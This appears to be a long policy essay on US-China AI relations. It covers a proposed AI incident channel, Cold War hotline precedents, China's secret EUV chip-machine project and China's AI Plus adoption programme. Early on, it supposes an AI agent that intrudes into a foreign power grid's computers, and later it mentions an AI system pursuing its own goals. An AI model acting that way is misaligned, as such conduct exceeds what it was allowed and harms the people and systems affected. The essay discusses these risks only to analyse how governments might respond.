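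The American company would probably be the first to understand what had happened, but the September agreement does not require it to tell anyone. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, but an intrusion that injured nobody might not qualify. If the company told Washington quickly, an official there would have to decide whether to use the channel. Because the agent had not damaged anything, that official might see a mistake that the company could fix by morning, while a Chinese official would see foreign software inside the power grid. The two officials could apply Bessent's national security threshold to the same facts and reach different answers.

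Any warning from Washington would have to reach someone in Beijing who could both tell the power company to disconnect its computers and stop the security services from retaliating. A message to a trade negotiator in the middle of the night might reach the right person too late, and a 48-hour limit would be useless.

The recipient would also have to believe that the intrusion was an accident, though a deliberate attacker would have every reason to call it one too. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 30 percent chance of an accident. They expect a government to send an explanation in 90 percent of real accidents, and to send the same explanation as a cover story in 60 percent of deliberate attacks. The chance of an accident, once the message arrives, is:

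- (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39 percent

So a bare assurance hardly changes their minds. Suppose the Americans also list the servers the agent is using and say exactly when it will stop, and it stops at that time. If an attacker would give up an operation like this only 5 percent of the time, the chance that the incident was an accident rises to 89 percent. The numbers are made up, but they show why a channel for AI incidents should carry technical details that the recipient can check. Both governments would hesitate to provide such details, which could reveal what a model can do and how it got in.

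Johnson did not have this problem in 1967. Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could watch where the aircraft went.

A later Cold War arrangement may be a better model for AI than the leaders' hotline. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock and exchange standard notices about missile launches and other military activities. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 American officials used it to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Even a working channel like this can't make the other side admit anything, but regular notices about AI would give officials practice at identifying incidents and finding the right person to contact before an emergency.

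### Inspectors and treaties

The hotline is the least demanding of the nuclear institutions that people propose as models for AI. An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have to inspect companies' advanced chips and the records of how those chips were used. The records would include commercial secrets, and perhaps military ones.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty would be an even less suitable model for relations between the United States and China. It recognises the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including both countries, as nuclear-weapon states. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections, while the five choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI treaty on the same terms would require inspections in other countries but let the two leading AI powers choose which of their own civilian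 sites to open.

It would also need a criterion equivalent to the nuclear explosion for deciding which countries belonged in the privileged group. It could not recall open-weight models such as Kimi K3. To enforce a ban on possessing a model people had already downloaded, inspectors would have to search private computers around the world. They could do more about the next generation of models by monitoring the large data centres where companies train them.

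American and Soviet inspectors eventually examined each other's missiles under bilateral treaties, starting with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Those treaties are closer precedents for Washington and Beijing, but neither government is near such an agreement on AI. Michael Kratsios said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In October, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control suited AI at this stage. He answered, "The short answer is no." He cited the two countries' different views of the risks and the lack of data to base negotiations on (China Daily, 2026, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*).

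### Racing and talking at the same time

The nuclear comparison can support cooperation with China as easily as a race against it. Dario Amodei used it in January 2026 to argue against selling chips to China. In September he called for slower development of frontier models, which he said would require cooperation with China, but he still warned against letting China become the dominant AI power. Trump's officials have also invoked the Manhattan Project and then proposed a hotline. Bessent sees no conflict between keeping the American lead and agreeing on human control of military operations.

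Cold War history supports him on this point. In the summer of 1963 the two superpowers opened the hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, yet the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold over the next two decades. The hotline helped them avoid misunderstandings while they continued to compete. An incident channel would therefore probably do little for people who want to slow AI development, and people who want to win the race have little reason to oppose one.

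The channel may not prove useful. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Suspicion is another obstacle. Asia Times reported that before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. An official who held that view might treat an American warning as an attempt to learn about Chinese systems or slow their development.

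The hotline opened ten weeks after the signing of the 1963 memorandum, so an unfinished AI channel in mid-November was not alarming. It is more worrying that Trump and Xi published only an intention to build a channel, whereas the 1963 negotiators had already specified the cable routes, equipment and encryption when they signed.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace nonetheless called information sharing "an obvious win for both sides". His colleague Matt Sheehan hoped for technical exchanges on testing and containing models, which would not require either country to accept binding limits. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued that even a limited official dialogue matters, because Chinese officials need approval from the top before they can engage. He suggested "selective sharing", in which the two governments begin by exchanging a little information about incidents of concern,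 including some already public. The break-in at the Australian portal would be a good first case, since officials could compare, without revealing secrets, how each country would have classified it and whom they would have called.

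## China's secret project to build a chip-making machine

China's effort to build a chip-making machine is probably the closest parallel to the Manhattan Project in the US-China competition. It is a closed programme, meaning a secret, centrally directed state effort to build one defined thing. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that scientists in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype early in 2025, and that people with knowledge of the project called it China's version of the Manhattan Project.

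### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography is the step in chip-making that prints circuits onto silicon. A machine projects a shrunken image of the circuit onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The finest detail it can print is roughly:

- *k* × wavelength / NA

NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* depends on the rest of the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so with *k* at 0.3 they print details of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so with the same *k* they can print details of about 12 nanometres, even with a lower NA of 0.33.

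EUV light is difficult to make and to direct. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and mirrors have to direct it instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections. A weak light source or slightly poor mirrors would therefore make the machine too slow to be useful.

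Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, for around $250 million each. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). ASML told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer in China. Chinese chipmakers can partly make up for the lack of EUV machines by using DUV machines to print several patterns in turn on the same layer, but this costs more and spoils more chips.

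Because a single company makes the best machines, Washington had to persuade only the Dutch government to keep them out of China. A working Chinese machine would undo much of that control.

### The laboratory in Shenzhen

The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. The Chinese engineers tried to match the size of an ASML machine, which is about as big as a school bus, but failed and made theirs many times larger to get more power. By December 2025 the prototype was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

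The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML. One of them received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues, who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. The project salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hide the real buyer.

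The government runs the project, and the electronics company Huawei coordinates a network of firms and research institutes with thousands of engineers. Huawei employees on chip teams often sleep on site during the working week. The company keeps the teams apart, so few people know the scope of the work.

Most of this account comes from people whom Reuters did not name. Two of them described the prototype's condition and gave the target dates. A third supported the account of Huawei's coordinating role, and another person independently confirmed the false identity cards. Chinese authorities and Huawei did not respond to Reuters' questions.

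The recruitment of experts is better documented. In policy papers that Reuters reviewed, the government promised chip specialists working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). Patent filings show that a team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, applied for eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. That may be unfair, since European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track former employees.

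### Reports since December 2025

No report since then has shown that the prototype can make chips. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) found that no primary source had ever confirmed earlier claims of trial EUV production at Huawei. In September Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed on the record to foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but said it still relied on DUV, according to 凤凰网's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026).

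In June the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it. In *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, Liu (2026) explains that some people in the industry ridiculed the idea because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs extensive installation. 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) cites a list of 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China. The list is good evidence that no complete machine was smuggled in, but it can't rule out smuggled parts.

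Progress on DUV machines has been more visible. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a single unnamed source who said that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, began producing them in July. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

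In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of the parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the light source was three to five years from mass production. ASML's light sources produced about 10 watts in 2012, and ASML did not demonstrate the 250 watts it needed for commercial production until 2017. If light were the only limit, a wafer would take about 17 times as long to expose at 15 watts as at 250.

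Two Korean engineering professors quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suggested political reasons for publicising such a weak device. Ahn Jin-ho thought China might want to persuade Washington that export restrictions were pointless, and Kim Hyung-joon pointed out that state-funded researchers have to show results.

### "Two Bombs, One Satellite"

China has its own precedent for a secret state mobilisation in "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite between the 1950s and the 1970s. Chinese leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955. The Soviet Union promised in 1957 to provide a sample bomb, but went back on the promise in June 1959 and withdrew its advisers the following year. Chinese officials named the bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal.

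In 1962 the Communist Party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, with the authority to direct ministries, factories and the army. The main results came quickly:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| October 1964 | First atomic bomb test |
| October 1966 | Test of a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead |
| June 1967 | First hydrogen bomb test |
| April 1970 | First satellite |

China's nuclear bomb programme used methods much like those in Shenzhen. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked on the bomb under a false name for 17 years. In 1999 the government honoured 23 scientists for their part in the programme, most of whom had studied abroad. Foreign refusals to share technology also made both efforts urgent.

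The programme was very costly for a poor country, and it continued through the famine of 1959 to 1961, although some leaders wanted to slow it down. People who recall it as a model for new technology seldom mention the cost or the famine, or the state projects that failed. One of those was the Y-10, a large passenger jet that the government ordered in 1970. It flew in 1980 but never entered regular airline service, and the project ended a few years later. The Y-10 may be the more relevant warning for a chip-making machine, which, like an airliner, has to work every day at a bearable cost.

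In October 2019 the Party's Central Committee called for today's version, a "new whole-nation system", to develop "key core technologies" within a market economy. Ministries did nearly everything in the 1960s, but officials now also rely on companies such as Huawei. The Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to direct the work. Its head, Ding Xuexiang, is a close associate of Xi, and state media have identified him as in charge of semiconductor strategy. In October 2025 the Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" in chips and several other fields.

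### Why the task suits a closed programme

A Manhattan Project for AGI would have no clear end point, but the engineers in Shenzhen know what they have to build. ASML has shown that such a machine can be built and which technical route works. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China had the advantage of not "starting from zero". China can also divide the machine into parts, such as the light source, mirrors and moving stages, and give each to a separate team.

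Lithography is also a single bottleneck, unlike AI models. Several Chinese companies already train good models, so a secret state project to build one would mostly duplicate their work. But none of these companies can buy an EUV machine or afford to develop one alone.

The state can also supply a buyer. A chipmaker would normally avoid an unproven machine, because a fault could ruin months of production. For DUV, Huawei has been investing in equipment suppliers and helping get their machines into factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein quoted by Stanciuc, said the effort needed "a central orchestrating power". The Manhattan Project likewise had one customer that would take the product at almost any price.

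The Soviet atomic bomb is a closer precedent than the American one, because Soviet scientists also copied a rival's working design with help from insiders. The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber is closer still. Stalin ordered it in 1945, and engineers worked from aircraft that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. They took one apart, measured roughly 100,000 parts and flew their copy, the Tu-4, in May 1947. But Soviet factories could make most of those parts, with some changes, whereas nobody outside ASML's supply chain has yet made EUV mirrors good enough for commercial chips.

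### What secrecy cannot supply

The people who spoke to Reuters said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because researchers had trouble obtaining optics like those from Zeiss. Time and money will help with this, but a mirror is harder to copy than a drawing because an engineer can measure the finished surface without learning how Zeiss polished and coated it.

*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Access to a machine can teach engineers about its components and some of its design, but it can't give them years of trial-and-error experience, relationships with suppliers or the ability to keep the machine running. Thousands of processes have to work together within tiny tolerances, and small errors in temperature, vibration or alignment can ruin the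 chips. Former ASML employees bring some of this knowledge, but each knew only part of the system.

Secrecy may make the last stages of the project harder. ASML spent years testing its machines with the chipmakers who would use them, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to help pay for its research. Engineers who don't know what the next team is doing will find it harder to trace a fault that involves both teams' parts. But the Chinese project has a practical reason for secrecy, since it depends on foreign parts and recruits that other governments would try to cut off.

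Estimates of China's progress also differ because they refer to different things. The table sets the Chinese dates beside ASML's.

| Step | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2001 | Early 2025 |
| First working test chip | 2008 | Official goal 2028; insiders expect 2030 |
| Commercial production | 2019 | Late 2030s, in the forecast by Low and colleagues |

ASML's customers needed eleven years to get from a test chip to commercial production, so China could meet its 2028 goal and still be a decade away from making advanced chips in quantity. Reuters treated 2030 as years ahead of analysts' expectations, but the analysts were estimating when China would match the West, which is much harder than producing a few working chips. Low and colleagues start from ASML's history, then consider what might make China faster, such as state support and the chance to learn from ASML's technical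 choices. Because their forecast is based on one company's history, it could easily be off by several years.

The companies' estimates are less optimistic about China, but the companies also have more of a stake in the question. The head of Zeiss puts China about 15 years behind in EUV, according to *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard* (Rahmoune, 2026). *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said 10 to 15 years in November 2026. ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024, so either China has gained no ground since or the figure is a rough guess. Fouquet also argues that a complete ban on DUV sales would drive China to develop its own machines faster. ASML made about 16 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026, so it would benefit if governments accepted both claims.

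The Chinese government could decide that slow, expensive EUV machines were worth running because it wants independence more than profit. Those machines might make enough chips for the military, which needs fairly few. But AI companies need millions of chips, and ASML expected to deliver about 65 more EUV machines in 2026. A handful of crude Chinese machines would do little to close the gap in computing power.

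## China's AI Plus programme and the comparison with electricity

China is building its chip-making machine in secret, but its largest AI programme, AI Plus, is public. Through AI Plus, the government is trying to get factories, hospitals, schools and public offices to use AI. People who favour this approach often compare AI to electricity. If they are right, the country that uses AI most widely will gain the most, whether or not it has the best model.

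### How electricity spread

Thomas Edison opened a power station in lower Manhattan in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories took advantage of electric power. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1900 and about half around 1920. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's station opened.

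Factory design caused part of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and saved little. Owners gained much more by giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to hurry.

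Private utilities also neglected customers who were expensive to reach. Only about one American farm in ten had electricity in 1935, when President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration. The agency made low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives, which built their own power lines, and by 1950 more than three-quarters of farms had electricity. This is a precedent for state-led adoption, in which a government uses targets, subsidies, procurement and standards to speed up the use of a technology. The task was easier than China's, though, because farmers already knew what they wanted electricity for.

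### Ding's theory of diffusion and power

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who thinks a crash programme is the wrong model for AI, argues that slow changes like this determine which countries become great powers. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, which improve over time and have uses in most sectors. In his view, the advantage goes to the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy, which takes decades. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, contrasts this argument with the theory that countries rise by dominating a few leading industries.

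How widely a country uses AI could matter more than how good its models are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts costs by 10 percent for the companies that adopt it, and that these companies make up a fifth of the country's economy. The country saves 2 percent overall. A rival's model cuts costs by only 8 percent, but companies in half of its economy use it, so the rival saves 4 percent. To get ahead without spreading AI further, the first country would need a model that cut costs by more than 20 percent.

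Ding tests the theory on three periods. During the first Industrial Revolution, Britain spread iron machinery through many industries. France had excellent schools for elite engineers, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which let manufacturers of many goods produce interchangeable parts.

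Electricity plays a small part in that case because Ding thinks it spread too late to explain an American rise that was well under way before 1914. Electricity is still a good example of how long a general-purpose technology takes to produce benefits, but it is weaker evidence that adopting one makes a country a great power.

The most recent case is Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding argues that it didn't because American workplaces used computers more widely and had far more software engineers and computer scientists to draw on. Japan's financial crash around 1990 and its ageing population also contributed, and it is hard to say how much of the difference computers made.

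Ding argues that ordinary engineering skills mattered most in all three periods. Engineers have to adapt a general-purpose technology to each factory or office, and a country with a few brilliant inventors may not have enough engineers to do this. American land-grant colleges, for example, trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Applied to AI, the theory favours good courses at hundreds of ordinary universities over a larger budget for the best laboratory. Ding judged in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to develop these skills. But China trains more than a million engineers a year, so this judgement depends heavily on how many of them learn to work with AI.

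Three periods are few for testing the theory, and the United States also had a huge domestic market, cheap resources and mass immigration. Historians can choose the important technology after they know which country won. The theory is about economic power over decades, but a narrow industry can matter sooner in war. Germany's lead in chemicals let it make nitrates from air for explosives in the First World War after the British navy cut off its imports from Chile.

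### Will AI spread faster?

AI could spread much faster than electricity did because most of its users already have phones and computers, so it needs no new wires to reach them. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by roughly the same percentage each year. The ratio for electric motors in American factories went from 1:19 in 1900 to 1:1 in 1920, or about 16 percent growth a year. A survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 44.6 percent used generative AI in August 2024 and 54.6 percent a year later. The ratio for generative AI therefore grew by 49 percent in one year, about three times the yearly rate for electric motors.

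But the two figures describe different kinds of change. An employee who asks a chatbot to draft an email is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor without reorganising the work. That reorganisation was the slow part of electrification, and for AI it could mean changing who approves a loan or how a hospital keeps its records. A company may have to persuade its regulators, insurers and staff before it can make such changes.

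A more serious objection is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to design better versions of itself and plan how companies will use them. If AI agents could study a company's procedures and redesign them, a shortage of engineers would matter much less. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leading country's model might eventually save companies 25 or 30 percent while its rival's saves 8 percent. In the invented example, that gap would put the country with the better model ahead. Ding's theory is most convincing if AI progress continues at a pace that other countries can follow.

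The comparison with electricity also tends to hide some of AI's dangers. Electricity kills people through fires and shocks, which governments addressed with wiring codes and inspections. AI raises concerns that electricity never did, such as a system pursuing its own goals or helping someone design a pathogen. An official who thinks only of electricity will probably plan for accidents and job losses before those risks.

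### The directive of August 2025

On 26 August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. Chinese leaders had launched AI Plus at an economic conference in December 2024, but the directive was the first detailed account of it. It covers six areas:

- **Science and technology:** AI models for research, shared scientific data and faster development of products.
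- **Industry:** AI in the design and production of goods, in services and in farming, including drones and smart farm machinery.
- **Consumption:** connected cars, household robots, AI phones and digital assistants.
- **Livelihoods:** tutoring, help with medical diagnosis, care for old people and training for workers.
- **Governance:** city services, disaster warnings, policing and environmental monitoring.
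- **Global cooperation:** open-source technology and help for poorer countries.

The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It wants China to be an "intelligent society" by 2035.

The State Council did not say what the 70 percent is a percentage of. It could be the share of new phones with an AI assistant, of people who use one, or of companies with an agent at work. China could reach the target for phones as people replace old ones, without anyone working differently, but 70 percent of companies relying on AI agents would transform the economy.

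Whether the target's pace is plausible also depends on the definition. Going from 70 to 90 percent in three years requires the ratio of users to non-users to grow by about 57 percent a year, compared with 16 percent for electric motors in American factories. That is plausible for a phone feature but much less so for reorganised production lines. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, takes the target to cover wide parts of the economy, which would make it harder to meet.

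Sheehan writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that Chinese leaders often make targets like those in AI Plus too vague to check. He thinks the targets matter less as exact measures than as a signal to officials and companies that AI is a priority.

### Who carries it out

Sheehan describes the process as "call-and-response". The central leadership announces a goal and lists hundreds of things that might help. Local officials then look for something they can do, because they expect better performance ratings and faster promotion in return. Companies follow the subsidies. After the 2017 AI plan, for example, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund and offered each company that moved there 5 million yuan for research. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through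 security cameras.

Cities also give companies computing vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting time in a data centre. In July 2025, a month before the directive, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing, 300 million for the use of AI models and 100 million for data. The vouchers lower the cost of trying AI, but they pay for computing whether or not the project proves useful.

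Open-weight models cost even less to try. A hospital can download one from DeepSeek or Alibaba and run it on its own machines, without paying for a licence or sending patient records to another company. The State Council asked universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and to recognise them when evaluating academic staff. It also wants companies to sell ready-made models and agents as services, since most small businesses cannot build their own.

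The State Council plans national "pilot bases" where companies can develop and test applications for an industry. It tells officials to allow for trial and error, which matters because a failed project can damage an official's career. The directive also provides for government procurement, common standards and the release of copyrighted material from publicly funded projects as training data. But it has no overall budget, so local governments, state-owned companies and private investors have to provide much of the money.

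The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, is in charge of AI Plus, and other ministries write plans for their own sectors. *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), issued by the NDRC and the National Energy Administration, calls for research platforms and training bases in the energy industry. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for selecting 1,000 companies as examples for others and for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose AI models. Officials can count all of these, unlike progress toward the 70 percent target, but a company can be selected as an example without becoming more productive.

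The State Council also wants AI teaching at every level of education, and the Ministry of Education issued its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) in April. If Ding is right about the importance of ordinary skills, this teaching could matter more than any subsidy, but its results will take years to appear.

### The Five-Year Plan and the first results

In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for full implementation of AI Plus in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It also told the country to seize the "commanding heights" in the industrial application of AI. The National People's Congress approved the final plan in March 2026. Provinces and cities write their own five-year plans to match the national one, so local officials now have a reason to keep working on AI after the initial excitement fades.

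The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a government body, counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million in December 2025. About three-quarters of that year's growth came by June, before the State Council published its directive. DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 and the spread of free chatbots probably explain more of the growth than AI Plus does.

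Use of computing has grown even faster. Chinese officials measure it in tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes. The head of the National Data Administration reported about 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. But an AI agent can use millions of tokens on one programming task, so a fairly small number of companies could account for much of the increase.

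Officials also put the size of China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which would mean China reached the 2017 plan's 2030 target of 1 trillion five years early. But the figure measures AI companies' sales, and AI Plus is meant to make their customers more productive. Higher productivity would be the best evidence of success, but one year is too short to separate the programme's effect from those of tariffs, falling house prices and other changes in the economy.

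### How many people use AI?

In the best-known comparison of the two countries, Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age people in the United States and 15.4 percent in China used generative AI. The gap has since widened, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| Period | United States | China | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
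| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | 10.9 |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% | 12.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | 14.9 |

IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives an American figure of 33.0 percent for the second quarter of 2026 and a world average of 18.8 percent.

Microsoft uses device data rather than a survey to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts with anonymous data from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for people who use other devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps, leaves out AI built into other software, and has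 limited coverage in parts of China.

Those limits probably lower the Chinese figure more than the American one. Many people in China do nearly everything online through a phone, often inside large apps such as WeChat, which added DeepSeek to its search function in early 2025. China's increase of 0.1 points in the first quarter of 2026 was the smallest of any economy in Microsoft's table, even though Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had just spent billions of yuan on Lunar New Year giveaways to attract people to their AI apps. These efforts probably had more effect than the figure shows.

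CNNIC's figure of 602 million users, or 42.8 percent of China's population, is nearly four times as large as Microsoft's. Microsoft's figure for the same half-year is 16.3 percent of working-age people, which would be about 160 million. CNNIC surveys residents aged six and over, so it includes schoolchildren and pensioners, but they can't account for most of the difference. People may also tell a survey that they use AI when they have tried it only once or twice.

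American estimates of AI use differ just as much. Bick and his colleagues' survey put it at 54.6 percent when Microsoft's estimate was below 30 percent. The Census Bureau, which surveys businesses, used to ask whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function in late 2025, the figure rose to about 18 percent.

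| Source | Who was counted | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64, estimated from software data | Using a generative AI product during the quarter | US 31.3%, China 16.4% (early 2026) |
| CNNIC | Chinese residents aged six and over | Telling a survey that they use generative AI | 42.8% of China's population (December 2025) |
| Bick and colleagues | Americans aged 18–64 | Telling a survey that they use it, at work or elsewhere | 54.6% (August 2025) |
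| Census Bureau | American businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | About 18% (late 2025) |

China appears to be ahead if CNNIC's figure is compared with the Census Bureau's, but behind in Microsoft's data. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked people in 47 countries the same questions in late 2024 and early 2025, and found that Chinese employees were much more likely than American ones to use AI at work. But they relied on online panels, which in China tend to leave out older and rural people.

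The evidence therefore doesn't settle which country uses AI more, but it does show that each has tens or hundreds of millions of users, far more than a year or two earlier. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* notes that the United States leads in AI innovation but ranks only 21st in adoption. The top two countries are the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which is likely to become a superpower. A country's size and what its people do with AI matter as well as its rate of adoption.

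### Robots in factories

China's lead is much clearer in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 295,000 new robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in American ones. Around 2 million robots were working in China, roughly five times as many as in the United States. Chinese companies made 57 percent of the robots that Chinese factories bought that year.

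China also has many more factory workers, which accounts for part of the difference in the totals. In 2023 it had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, about 60 percent more than the 295 in the United States.

Most of these machines repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, and use little or no recent AI. Robot counts are therefore poor evidence that AI Plus is working, but they do suggest that Chinese manufacturers can install complicated equipment on a huge scale, with engineers to maintain it and officials willing to subsidise it. This ability is close to what Ding means by the ability to spread a technology, and it counts against his view that the United States is better placed, at least in manufacturing.

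### The sceptics' case

Singer predicted within a week of the directive that the programme would fall short of its aims. He and Sheehan compare it with Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign that helped bring mobile payments, food delivery and online services to most of the country. Geopolitechs' *China Releases AI Plus Policy* points out that delivery apps connected restaurants with customers without changing the food. A restaurant owner could join in an afternoon, whereas using AI to control a factory's production takes months of work by people who understand both the machinery and the software.

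Singer makes the same point about hospitals, which would have to fit AI into their medical procedures, existing computer systems and legal duties. This work requires investors willing to wait several years, and China has fewer of them than it did in 2015. Sheehan cites data showing that investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Many investors lost money or confidence when the government cracked down on technology companies after 2020.

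Local governments are also short of money because they sell less land to property developers. Sheehan cites an estimate that their revenue would fall to about 19 percent of GDP in 2025, from about 25 percent in 2015. Some have delayed paying staff or invented new fines. Cities in that position will struggle to subsidise or buy much AI.

Demand may be weak even where money is available. Chinese companies have long paid less for software than Western ones, partly because wages are lower, so a program that saves labour saves less money. When local governments and state-owned companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, found that adoption was "shallow, narrow, and slow". An official can announce that an office has installed a model even if nobody there uses it for important work.

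Local governments often waste money when they all respond to the same signal. Many built data centres in 2023 and 2024 that attracted few customers. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Companies also crowd into the same markets. In May 2024 DeepSeek's low prices started a price war in which Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent and Baidu made two free. If nobody makes a profit, the smaller companies that would adapt AI to hospitals and factories may not survive.

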